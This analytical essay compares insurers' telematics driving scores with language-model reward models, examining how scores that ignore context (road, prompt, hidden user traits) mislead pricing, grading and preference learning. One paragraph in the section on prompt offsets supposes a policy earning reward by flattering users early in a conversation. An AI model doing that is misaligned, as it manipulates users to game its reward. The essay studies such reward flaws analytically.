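# Scoring Behaviour Without Its Context: What Telematics Insurance Shows About Reward Models

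## Driving scores, reward models and the context they leave out

Telematics systems record how, when and where someone drives, using a fitted device, the car itself or a phone. Car insurers use these records to set premiums, alongside older rating factors such as age, address and claims history. A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually trained on human preferences, that scores another model's output with a number. AI developers use these scores to train language models, including the ones behind chat assistants.

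Telematics scoring and reward models come from unrelated industries, but both turn behaviour into a single number. Insurers can use that number to raise a driver's premium, and developers use it to train a language model. Both techniques can go wrong when the number depends on the action and hardly at all on the situation. A driver who brakes hard because a dog has run into the road can get the same score as one who brakes hard after following too closely. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores whatever the request will penalise a one-word reply even when the user asked for one.

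### How a telematics score is made

*Telematics in Insurance* (Qi, Woolway and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pay-as-you-drive cover, which charges mainly for distance, from pay-how-you-drive cover, which charges for driving style. Some insurers add coaching and alerts. Scores for harsh braking and acceleration belong to the schemes based on driving style.

Driving scores are computed from a stream of sensor readings. Chan, Tseung and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mining of Telematics Data*, used records from more than 1,600 devices in cars insured in Romania. Each device recorded the date, time, position and speed once a minute, and made an extra entry whenever it detected a harsh event. Phone data needs more processing, because a phone can lie at any angle in the car. Madden, in *Telematics in Auto Insurance*, a slide deck from the telematics company CMT, lists the steps as collecting the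 readings, correcting for time and orientation, extracting the risky events and matching the trip to a map. Qi and colleagues note that a phone resting loosely in a cupholder can register a sharp corner as a gentle one, while one on a seat can register small vibrations as harsh events.

A harsh event is braking or acceleration that exceeds a set threshold, and insurers use different thresholds. American Family Insurance counts any loss of speed of more than 6.5 miles per hour in one second. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* gives a figure of about 7. Tesla, which insures its own cars, uses 0.3g in version 2.2 of its score, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* converts this to 6.7 miles per hour in one second. The Romanian devices used 0.5g, or roughly 11 miles per hour per second, and recorded events above 1.5g separately. So a stop at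 8 miles per hour per second is harsh for all three American insurers but would not count as harsh on the Romanian devices. Each stop that passes the threshold adds one to a count, which does not record why the driver braked.

Someone who drives more will brake more, so a count of sudden brakes needs to be divided by exposure, the amount of driving. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (So, Boucher and Valdez, 2021) presents an artificial insurance dataset that gives sudden brakes and accelerations per 1,000 miles, at several thresholds between 6 and 14 miles per hour per second. Version 2.2 of Tesla's score instead measures hard braking as the time spent slowing at more than 0.3g as a percentage of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1g.

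The choice of divisor can reverse a ranking of drivers. Suppose one driver covers 1,000 motorway miles with 100 seconds of braking, 5 of them hard, and another covers 1,000 city miles with 2,000 seconds of braking, 20 of them hard. Measured by hard braking per mile, the city driver looks four times worse. Measured by hard braking as a share of all braking time, the motorway driver looks five times worse (5% against 1%). Both figures are correct, but only the second makes a rough allowance for roads that demand a lot of braking.

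The next step combines the rates into a score. Tesla publishes its whole formula. In version 3.0, according to Tesla's *Safety Score*, the company first predicts collisions per million miles (PCF, for predicted collision frequency) and then converts the prediction to a scale from 0 to 100. With rounded coefficients:

PCF = 0.3278 × 1.2590^(hard braking) × 1.0078^(aggressive turning) × five more factors of the same form

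Safety Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

The remaining factors cover following distance, speeding, late-night driving, unbuckled driving and forced shut-offs of the driver-assistance system. A driver with zero on every factor scores 100. If hard braking keeps its version 2.2 definition, each extra percentage point of hard braking multiplies predicted collisions by about 1.26, so a driver with 1% hard braking and no other fault scores about 95, and one with 3% scores about 81. Tesla fitted the formula to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving. The formula has no term for road type or weather, though the late-night factor does account for time of day.

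Other scores are harder to interpret. In *Development of Telematics Safety Scores in Accordance with Regulatory Compliance*, Peiris, Jeong and Zou (2025) used a neural network to reduce ten telematics features to one safety score between 0 and 1. They then added the score to a standard statistical model of claim frequency, alongside traditional features such as the car's age.

Finally, the insurer uses the score to set the premium. Tesla starts new customers at an assumed score of 90 and can adjust the price monthly. The car's home address also affects the price, so the premium crudely accounts for some of the context that the score leaves out. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) found that nine of 16 insurers with telematics programmes used a scale from 0 to 100. It also found that in 2023 the telematics score raised the renewal rate for 23.6% of the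 enrolled contracts it counted and lowered it for 31.2%.

### How a reward model is made

To collect training data for a reward model, developers usually have a person read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. According to *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field (Wu, 2025), they train the model on many such choices, typically starting from a language model with an added output that produces one number. This number is the reward, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response.

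The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))))

If both responses have the same reward, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. If y1's reward is 1 point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

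The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 points to the reward for every response to a given prompt would change no probability, so the human choices do not determine whether a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a reward of 3 on another. The formula also works for a reward that does not depend on the prompt x. Although the prompt appears in the notation, it affects the reward only if the reward model learns to use it in training.

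The developer then uses the reward model to train another model, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. No person needs to look at the new responses, and Wu describes the score at this stage as a proxy for human judgment.

Some developers replace the human judge with a language model, and some train reward models that write a critique, with or without a number. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the human choices without a separate reward model. Rule-based rewards, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, need no preference data.

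### Context-blind scores

Let a be an action and c its context, which is the road, weather and traffic for a driver, and the prompt, user and state of the task for an AI model. A score is context-blind if it depends only on the action, s(a), when the task requires a score that also depends on the context, s(a, c). A score can also be partly context-blind. Tesla's, for example, accounts for the hour of the night but misses the rest of the context.

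A score can leave out context for two different reasons. Either nobody recorded the context, or it was among the inputs and the model learned to ignore it.

In insurance, context is often missing from the data itself, although telematics can collect some of it. The Society of Actuaries (2025) lists road type and road conditions among the things telematics systems collect, along with hard braking and rapid acceleration. The Maryland regulator's list of what its 16 insurers collect includes location and trip route but not weather or traffic, though the regulator presents the list as a general picture, not a full inventory. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* quotes Progressive admitting that its technology cannot recognise defensive driving, such as braking suddenly for an animal or a pedestrian.

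Tesla has a partial fix for one such case. In version 2.2, hard braking does not count if the car detects a yellow traffic light. It still counts if the cameras miss the signal, which Tesla says can happen for reasons such as bad weather and low light.

Many insurers do without commercial traffic data partly because of its cost. Qi and colleagues estimate that the data would cost more than £4,000 for one study of 314 drivers over 12 days, which recorded about 930,000 short trip segments. That is about £13 per driver, though an insurer would presumably negotiate a better rate.

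Some insurers have the context but leave it out of the score. According to Madden's slides, CMT uses GPS to show the route and look up speed limits, but location is "not its own measurement". A hard brake on a clear road can therefore count the same as one in a traffic jam, even though the company could tell the two roads apart. In this case, at least, the company could fix the score with existing records.

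American Family Insurance grants that everyone sometimes has to brake for an animal or a car cutting in, but argues that a pattern of hard braking is often a sign of tailgating or distraction. That seems right when forced stops happen to drivers at random, since they tend to average out over months of driving. But forced stops caused by a particular commute will not average out, because the driver meets the same junctions every morning, and collecting more data only makes the measurement of the commute more precise.

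A reward model, by contrast, normally receives the most obvious piece of context, the prompt, along with the response. But training may do little to make it use the prompt. Suppose, as an invented example, that people prefer the longer of two responses on 80% of prompts, because most prompts call for an explanation, and the shorter one on the other 20%. A reward model that looked only at length could give the longer response a fixed lead of about 1.4 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula would then predict an 80% preference for it. The model's average training loss (the penalty for poor predictions, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) would fall from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.50. It would agree with people on 80% of prompts, which looks respectable, but it would be wrong on every prompt that called for brevity.

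This outcome is not inevitable. A reward model that used the prompt could bring the loss in the example close to zero, so training still pushes the model towards using the prompt. How far real reward models fall short of this has to be measured.

Reward models can also lack relevant records. A prompt may not reveal that the user is a nurse or a child, and a reward model that receives only an AI agent's final message has no information about the files the agent deleted earlier. Retraining on the same inputs cannot recover facts they don't contain. If the inputs contain the facts but the model doesn't use them, better training data or a different training objective might be enough.

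### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| Telematics insurance | Reward models |
| --- | --- |
| Driver | Policy |
| Harsh event | Surface feature of a response, such as its length |
| Road, weather and traffic | Prompt, user and state of the task |
| Safety score | Reward |
| Change in premium | Update to the policy |
| Crash or claim | Whether the response really served the user |

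The comparison between driving scores and reward models rests on their shared structure. A finding about drivers on busy roads is a reason to look for a similar fault in reward models, and may suggest how to look for it, but it is not evidence that the fault exists or that a correction that works for insurers would work on a reward model.

Reward models avoid one problem with driving scores. An insurer compares people who drove on different roads in different weather, so a driver can look bad just for living in a congested city. The standard preference comparison uses two responses to the same prompt, so any effect of the prompt that is the same for both responses cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. But the prompt can also change which response is better, as in the length example, and the reward model can still fail to account for that.

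The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that insurers eventually observe crashes, or at least the claims that follow them. Peiris and colleagues fitted their safety scores to claim counts, and Madden's slides compare CMT's scores with insurers' losses. This feedback is slow and sparse. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) reports that only about 4.3% of drivers in the artificial portfolio from So, Boucher and Valdez have any claim. But with enough drivers, an insurer can find out whether hard braking in city traffic predicts crashes as well as hard braking on an empty road does, and change the score if it does not.

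Most reward models have nothing equivalent to an insurance claim. Developers fit them to people's opinions about responses, and often check them against more opinions of the same kind. If the people giving those opinions overlooked the context, a reward model that copied them perfectly would repeat their mistake and still pass the check. Developers who use rule-based rewards are closer to the insurer's position. When a program has to pass its tests or a sum has a known answer, they observe an outcome and can compare a reward model's scores with it, one type of task at a time.

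## How missing context distorts a score

A score that doesn't account for the road can predict crashes correctly and still be wrong about how well someone drives. An invented example with two drivers shows how this happens, and much of the same arithmetic applies to reward models.

### Two drivers on different roads

Suppose the average driver brakes harshly 10 times per 1,000 km in the city and once per 1,000 km on motorways, and crashes 4 times per million km in the city and once per million km on motorways. Driver A does 90% of her driving in the city, and she brakes harshly and crashes at 0.8 times the average rate on both kinds of road. Driver B does 10% of his driving in the city, and his rates are 1.5 times the average on both.

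A's harsh brakes per 1,000 km come to 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) = 7.28, and B's to 1.5 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.85. The crash rates are calculated the same way.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh brakes per 1,000 km | 7.28 | 2.85 |
| Crashes per million km | 2.96 | 1.95 |
| Harsh brakes an average driver would have on the same roads | 9.10 | 1.90 |
| Observed brakes divided by expected brakes | 0.8 | 1.5 |

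An insurer who looked only at harsh brakes would correctly expect more crashes from A than from B. But A is the better driver on both kinds of road. She brakes harshly 8 times per 1,000 km in the city, compared with 15 for B, and 0.8 times on motorways, compared with 1.5. If B drove her routes, he would have 5.55 crashes per million km, nearly twice as many as she does. The type of road is a confounder, meaning it influences both the scored behaviour and the outcome.

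Pricing and grading therefore need different scores. A price should reflect the crashes an insurer can expect to pay for, including those that come from city driving. A grade should compare a driver with others in the same place, as the ratio of observed to expected brakes does. An insurer that grades by the raw count will tell A to improve and B to carry on. If it prices by the ratio, it will charge B almost twice as much as A, although A costs more to insure.

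The raw count isn't a very good basis for setting premiums either. A premium proportional to harsh brakes would charge A about 2.6 times as much as B, when her crash rate is only 1.5 times his. The count can also rank the drivers' risk in the wrong order. If B braked harshly and crashed at 2.5 times the normal rates, he would have 4.75 harsh brakes per 1,000 km, well below A's 7.28, but 3.25 crashes per million km, more than hers.

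### When the situation changes which action is right

In the two-driver example, the road multiplies everyone's rate by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so this is an additive context effect, which raises or lowers every score in a situation by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. An insurer can remove such an effect by subtracting the average for the road, or by dividing by the average on the original scale.

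Subtracting a road's average score doesn't correct the score for braking hard to avoid a child. Suppose that on an empty road braking hard is worth −1 and driving on is worth 0, while with a child in the road braking hard is worth 0 and driving on is worth −100. A context-blind score gives −1 for every hard brake and 0 for driving on. Subtracting any average m for the road changes these scores to −1 − m and −m. Driving on still scores one point higher than braking, whatever m is, although it should score 100 points lower when a child is in the road.

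This is a context interaction, meaning that the context changes which action is better. A correction that depends only on the road can't express it, so the score needs a term that depends on the combination of action and situation. Milder cases need this term too, such as when a hard brake is always the wrong choice but is worse on a wet road. Subtracting an average would then keep the actions in the right order but get the difference between their scores wrong.

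### What cancels in a reward model

The reward for response y to prompt x can be split in the same way:

r(x, y) = g(x) + h(x, y)

Let g(x) be the average reward for responses to prompt x, and let h(x, y) be the difference between response y's reward and that average. Because g(x) is the same for both responses, it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only h(x, y1) − h(x, y2).

It also drops out of the policy that training aims for. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from a reference model, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the best possible policy under this objective as

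π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding g(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator by exp(g(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

Some training algorithms remove g(x) by sampling several responses to a prompt and subtracting their average reward. Rewards of 4, 6 and 8 become −2, 0 and 2, and so do rewards of 14, 16 and 18. Without such a baseline, g(x) still doesn't change the best policy, but *Direct Preference Optimization* warns that the updates can vary so much that learning becomes unstable.

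A reward model that scored every response to a medical question 3 points too low would therefore do little harm in ordinary preference training. The driving equivalent would be comparing A and B only on the same street.

### Where the offset comes back

The offset g(x) matters again when someone compares scores from different prompts. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, it affects keeping the top fraction of a dataset and accepting every response above a fixed threshold. It does not affect choosing the best of several responses to one prompt or ranking policies by their average score on identical prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of value.

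Prompt length can distort which responses pass a threshold. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a set of prompts at the median length, all 17 of the released reward models they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the halves. For most of these models, a single cut-off would discard more responses to long prompts than to short ones, a difference the human ratings do little to justify.

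Rating agents on different tasks recreates the two-driver problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts, in 20 assignments, and ranked the models by average reward. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model.

The main *Poolwise* experiment suggests that developers should not always subtract g(x). It used 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest rewards. Selecting by the raw scores of six reward models gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then corrected each score by subtracting the average reward of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This did not change the ranking within any prompt, but it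 lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The reason is that some prompts in this dataset attracted better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflected that difference. Subtracting the prompt average removed that information. Selecting good responses from a mixed pool is closer to pricing than to grading, because the response's overall quality matters, including any part that came from an easy prompt. But g(x) is not always informative. In a related dataset, human ratings showed essentially no difference between prompts beyond chance, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the same six models' scores.

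A reward model that is better at comparing responses to the same prompt can be slightly worse at selecting responses from a whole pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger model size, the one trained without the target ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly slightly more often (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the whole pool had ratings 0.12 points lower. It is unclear how much this matters for training a policy. They detected no difference between policies trained on data filtered with raw scores and those trained on data filtered with corrected scores.

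The opposite mistake is to test a score across different prompts and then use it to choose between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores, but this fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect picking would have given.

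Most of the variation lay between prompts, so the judge's scores could correlate respectably with answer quality just by reflecting which prompts had good answers overall. Like the raw brake count, such scores can predict well and still be a poor basis for grading. Missing context is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 also gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs, and in an easier test with two responses, asking it directly which was better raised the achieved improvement from 21% to 61%.

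The offset also matters again when earlier actions affect the later state. Suppose a reward model scores every message in a conversation and adds 2 points whenever the user's last message was cheerful. For a single reply, the bonus cancels because every possible reply gets it. Over a whole conversation, the policy can earn the bonus by flattering the user early on. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore defines the equivalence of two rewards relative to how actions lead from one state to the next. A driver who can choose between the city and the motorway can similarly influence the context in which they are scored. Whether to correct for context that the agent brought about is a separate question.

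### Interactions do not cancel

No use of the score is safe from an error in h(x, y). The error affects the comparison between two responses, and therefore the training of the policy, as well as any selection across prompts.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give examples of how context can reverse a preference. A doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice on etiquette can vary from place to place. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write datasets of more than 20,000 examples based on such reversals. For every context in which one response is better, the data include another in which the other response to the same prompt is better. A score that ignores the added context ranks the two responses the same way both times, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

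They also split the error of a reward model into two parts. Let Δ be the true gap in value between two responses in the actual context c, and let D(c) be the gap the reward model would give if it knew that context. If the model instead assumes some context c′, its error is at most

|Δ − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(c′)|

Here |Δ − D(c)| is the error that remains when the model is given the right context, and |D(c) − D(c′)| is the extra error from using the wrong one. Suppose a technical answer is worth 2 points more than a plain one to a doctor. Told that the user is a doctor, a reward model puts the gap at 1.5, an error of 0.5. If it scores the answers as if the user were a patient, it puts the plain answer 1 point ahead, which adds 2.5 to the error. Making the model more accurate about what doctors want would barely help, while stating the user's profession in the prompt would remove most of the error.

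### When the labels depend on something the model never sees

That line is often missing from the training data as well. The people who chose between the responses knew who they were and what they wanted, but the reward model receives only the prompt, the responses and the choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who was choosing and the criterion they applied.

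One might expect a reward model to average over the hidden contexts and learn how valuable each response is to people overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training does something else. It ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other responses:

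Borda(y) = average over the other responses y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a response with a higher average win rate in the data gets a higher reward. Training adjusts each response's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because whenever the two differ, raising or lowering the reward improves the fit. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards must then rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

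The Borda result is best read as describing preference learning under ideal conditions. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any reward. Real reward models have to score all responses with one set of parameters, which can make matters worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two responses the wrong way round even when everyone agrees which is better.

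An invented example shows how strange the result can be. Suppose 60% of the people asking a question about a drug are clinicians and 40% are patients, and the prompt doesn't show which group the person asking belongs to. The three possible responses are a technical answer, a plain answer, and a padded version of the plain answer. From best to worst, clinicians rank them technical, plain, padded, while patients rank them plain, padded, technical.

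| Response | Wins against technical | Wins against plain | Wins against padded | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The technical answer beats each of the others head to head, but the plain answer gets the higher reward because its average is higher. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these numbers puts the plain answer about 0.3 points ahead of the technical one. The reward model would then predict that 58% of people prefer the plain answer, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other.

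Without the padded answer in the data, the technical answer wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and gets the higher reward, by about 0.4 points. The order of the two rewards therefore depends on whether the data include a third, worse answer, even though nobody changed their mind about the technical and plain answers. A reward model given information about who was asking would avoid this problem, because it could rank the technical answer first for clinicians and the plain answer first for patients, with or without the padded answer in the data.

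Hidden context can distort a score even when there are only two responses to compare, because a choice doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one over the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. To put numbers on it, suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of users choose the response without it, so the reward model learns to penalise mentioning it by about 1.4 points.

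Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that preference learning still ranks responses by their average value if the hidden context acts like random noise, independent from one response to the next and with the same reasonably behaved distribution for all of them. Hidden context can distort the ranking when it favours particular responses, as in both examples above. The same researchers proved that, in general, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues give an intuitive reason. A 50% win rate can arise because everyone is indifferent between two responses or because people split evenly into camps with strong opposing preferences.

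An insurer that leaves road data out of its model can still learn an average of what it cares about, which preference learning with missing context doesn't guarantee. If the insurer fits a flexible enough model to claim counts, the model will learn the average number of claims for drivers with a given score, across whatever roads they use. That average may still misjudge individual drivers.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that infers a new person's preferences from examples of their choices. They proved that its predictions stay wrong for some people even with unlimited examples, and that adding the time each person took to choose can fix this, because response times indicate how strong a preference is.

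Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real preference data, in which people had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. They checked how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model did so 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. On ordinary requests, the combined model judged helpfulness with 68% accuracy, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model.

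The criterion was probably not completely hidden in this experiment, because a dangerous request is a clue that harmlessness matters. A model that used the prompt well could have partly inferred the missing label. The 25% may therefore reflect both faults that can make a score context-blind: a fact missing from the inputs and a clue in the prompt that the model didn't fully use.

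## Whether harsh braking and acceleration predict an individual driver's crashes

In the invented example of two drivers, the driver with the higher raw count of harsh brakes would also crash more often, but only because she drove in the city. Studies of real drivers also have trouble separating driving style from location, and only those that account for the road, traffic and weather can start to do so.

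A study also has to count crashes. Crashes are rare and harsh events are common, so some researchers use harsh events as a substitute. Sun, Bi and colleagues (2021), in *Driving Risk Assessment Using Near-Miss Events*, used six days of data to sort 182 vehicles in China into five risk levels. Their outcomes were speeding, braking at high speed, harsh acceleration and harsh deceleration. Vehicles with a lower average speed had more harsh acceleration and deceleration, which suggests that busy streets play a part. But the data included no crashes, so the study can't show whether vehicles with more harsh events crash more.

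### Teenagers and volunteers under constant observation

Some of the highest correlations come from studies that did little to control for context. For *Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes?* (2012), Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues put accelerometers, GPS and cameras in the cars of 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia and followed them for 18 months. They counted hard stops, rapid starts, sharp turns and sudden swerves per mile driven. Simons-Morton's slides, *The Young Driver Problem* (2012), list 36 crashes and 238 near-crashes. Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* instead reports 37 crashes, and that 26 of the teenagers had at least one.

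Teenagers with more harsh events had more crashes and near-crashes, with a correlation of 0.60. A higher rate of harsh events in one month also predicted higher odds of a crash in the next (odds ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.12). The model's area under the curve was 0.76, meaning that it would rate a case that ended in a crash or near-crash as riskier than one that did not 76% of the time.

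The month-ahead test has an advantage because a hard stop during a crash can't help to predict that same crash. The model adjusted for mileage and for any crash or near-crash in the previous two months. These adjustments wouldn't account for differences in traffic if some of the teenagers lived near busier roads.

The slides also report braking and acceleration separately. On the usual measure of correlation, hard stops correlated strongly with crashes and near-crashes (0.71) and rapid starts only weakly (0.25). When Simons-Morton compared the teenagers' ranks instead of their actual rates, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. A few teenagers with very many rapid starts and ordinary crash records could explain why the first correlation for rapid starts was so low. The standard deviation of the rapid-start rate (3.8 per 100 miles) was larger than its average (2.7), so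 some of the rates must have been extreme.

A much larger project found a clearer link with braking. Miller, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior-Based Predictive Safety Analytics Phase II*, analysed data from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which recorded the everyday driving of about 3,500 people at six sites in the United States. Their event data contained 1,836 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes. They sorted braking and acceleration into three bands of force, the hardest starting at 0.35g. Across drivers, crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of 0.79 with hard braking and 0.41 with hard acceleration.

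The figure for acceleration may come almost entirely from the fact that people who accelerate hard also tend to brake hard. The correlation between the two habits was 0.56. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives the link between acceleration and crashes among drivers who brake hard equally often:

(0.407 − 0.787 × 0.560) / √((1 − 0.787²) × (1 − 0.560²)) ≈ −0.07

So hard acceleration adds practically nothing once hard braking is known. The reverse calculation leaves braking with a correlation of 0.74.

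### When a near-crash is a hard brake

The figure of 0.79 is partly circular. About four in five of the outcomes in Miller's data were near-crashes, and *Crashing Left vs. Right* explains that SHRP 2 defines a near-crash as an event in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, such as steering, braking or accelerating. A driver who avoids three collisions by braking hard therefore has three near-crashes and at least three hard brakes.

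The project's own data suggest that this overlap is large. Miller and colleagues compared 749 drivers' trips with and without a crash or near-crash. Trips with a crash or near-crash averaged 0.57 hard-braking events, and the other trips averaged 0.16. Because the same drivers made both kinds of trip, a general habit of braking hard can't explain the gap. Many of the extra hard brakes were probably the near-crashes themselves. Miller and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend defining near-crashes more strictly by their outcome.

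The overlap also makes the calculation about acceleration less reliable. If hard braking is partly a count of near-crashes, holding it constant also removes some of the variation in the outcome. The true link between acceleration and crashes could be somewhat stronger than −0.07 suggests.

Other datasets may have the same fault to varying degrees. According to *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data*, researchers use different criteria for near-crashes, so the same driving records can yield different numbers of them. One method it lists uses only thresholds for braking and sideways acceleration. A correlation between hard braking and near-crashes would mean very little under that definition, because hard braking is itself one of the criteria.

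The SHRP 2 data offer some support for the insurers' argument that hard braking is often a sign of tailgating. Drivers who spent more time between half a second and one second behind the car in front also braked hard more often, with a correlation of 0.38. But dense traffic pushes cars closer together and makes drivers brake, so this correlation has the same ambiguity as the others.

### Damage, accidents and claims

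Company records and insurance claims avoid the circularity because they record damage regardless of any braking threshold. In *Predicting Damage Incidents, Fines, and Fuel Consumption from Truck Driver Data*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2023) studied 180 drivers at a Dutch transport company over two years. The company had recorded 420 damage incidents, including minor ones that it never reported to its insurer. The trucks' recorders counted any slowing of more than 1.5 metres per second squared (about 0.15g) as a harsh brake. That is half of Tesla's threshold for cars, and drivers exceeded it about once an hour.

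Drivers who braked harshly more often had more incidents, even after a regression accounted for days worked, engine size, how often the driver changed trucks, the share of night driving and average speed. About 1.5 more harsh-braking events an hour, or one standard deviation, went with 0.6 more incidents, compared with an average of 2.3 per driver. If there were no link, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 4 times in 1,000 (p = 0.004).

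But a handful of drivers may account for much of this link. One of them averaged nearly 12 harsh brakes an hour. When Driessen and colleagues replaced every value with its rank among the 180 drivers, which limits the influence of extreme cases, the standardised coefficient for harsh braking fell from 0.21 to 0.10 and the p-value rose to 0.18. Ranking strengthened the link in the teenagers' data, so it doesn't always weaken such links.

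The types of incident also make a direct causal link doubtful. Only four of the 420 were rear-end collisions, where one would most expect hard braking to matter. At least 254 happened while the driver was reversing, manoeuvring or swinging out. Driessen and colleagues suggest a common cause, possibly the driver's personality or experience, or work that takes the driver into cities more often. Their regression did not include road type or traffic, and average speed and night driving are only rough stand-ins for them. Among the company's 70 trucks, those with smaller engines also had considerably more harsh braking (a correlation of −0.57).

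One result suggests that the drivers are part of the explanation. Harsh braking had a correlation of 0.00 with incidents for which another road user paid. If busy streets were the whole explanation, drivers who braked harshly should also have been hit by other people more often. This is a useful check, but it rests on just 32 incidents.

Two American studies used information about traffic. One, *The Use of Context-Sensitive Insurance Telematics Data in Auto Insurance Rate Making* (Ma and colleagues, 2018), combined accident data with second-by-second GPS records from a phone app. Driessen and colleagues give the sample as 503 drivers and more than 130,000 trips. Hard brakes, hard starts, speeding, travel at peak times and driving at a very different speed from other cars on the same stretch of road were all strongly linked to the accident rate. The comparison with other cars puts a driver's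 speed in context, but not their braking.

Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing Usage-Based Insurance*, combined phone GPS with road maps and changing traffic conditions. They found that the same driver behaves differently in different contexts, which fits the finding in *The Harsh Truth* (2026) that harsh events in Milan vary with the layout of the street. Drivers with more at-fault accidents also differed significantly in speed and "pedal operation". Pedal operation presumably covers both braking and accelerating, so this result can't show which of them matters. The two American papers came out of the same government-funded project, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

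The Romanian insurance data had more outcomes and better controls. Chan and colleagues analysed 1,458 policies with about 650 claims in total, including claims for damage to the insured car and for liability to others. Harsh events at first appear clearly linked to claims. In every four-hour period of the day, cars on policies with a claim had roughly 25% to 75% more harsh events per minute than cars on policies without one.

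Chan and colleagues then used a selection procedure to choose among vehicle characteristics, total driving time, speed, time of day, road type and counts of each kind of harsh event. They ran it on five overlapping subsets of the data and kept any variable selected at least three times. The procedure selected harsh braking, at a threshold of 0.5g, three times, just enough to include it in the final model. It never selected harsh acceleration, either for this model or for any of the alternatives they tried.

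The paper's abstract lists harsh braking among the factors associated with more claims, but the evidence for this in the final model is weak. The coefficient is 0.0011 per harsh brake, with a p-value of 0.13. A driver at the 75th percentile had 44 more harsh brakes than one at the 25th, which would mean about 5% more claims. The 95% interval runs from about 1% fewer claims to 12% more.

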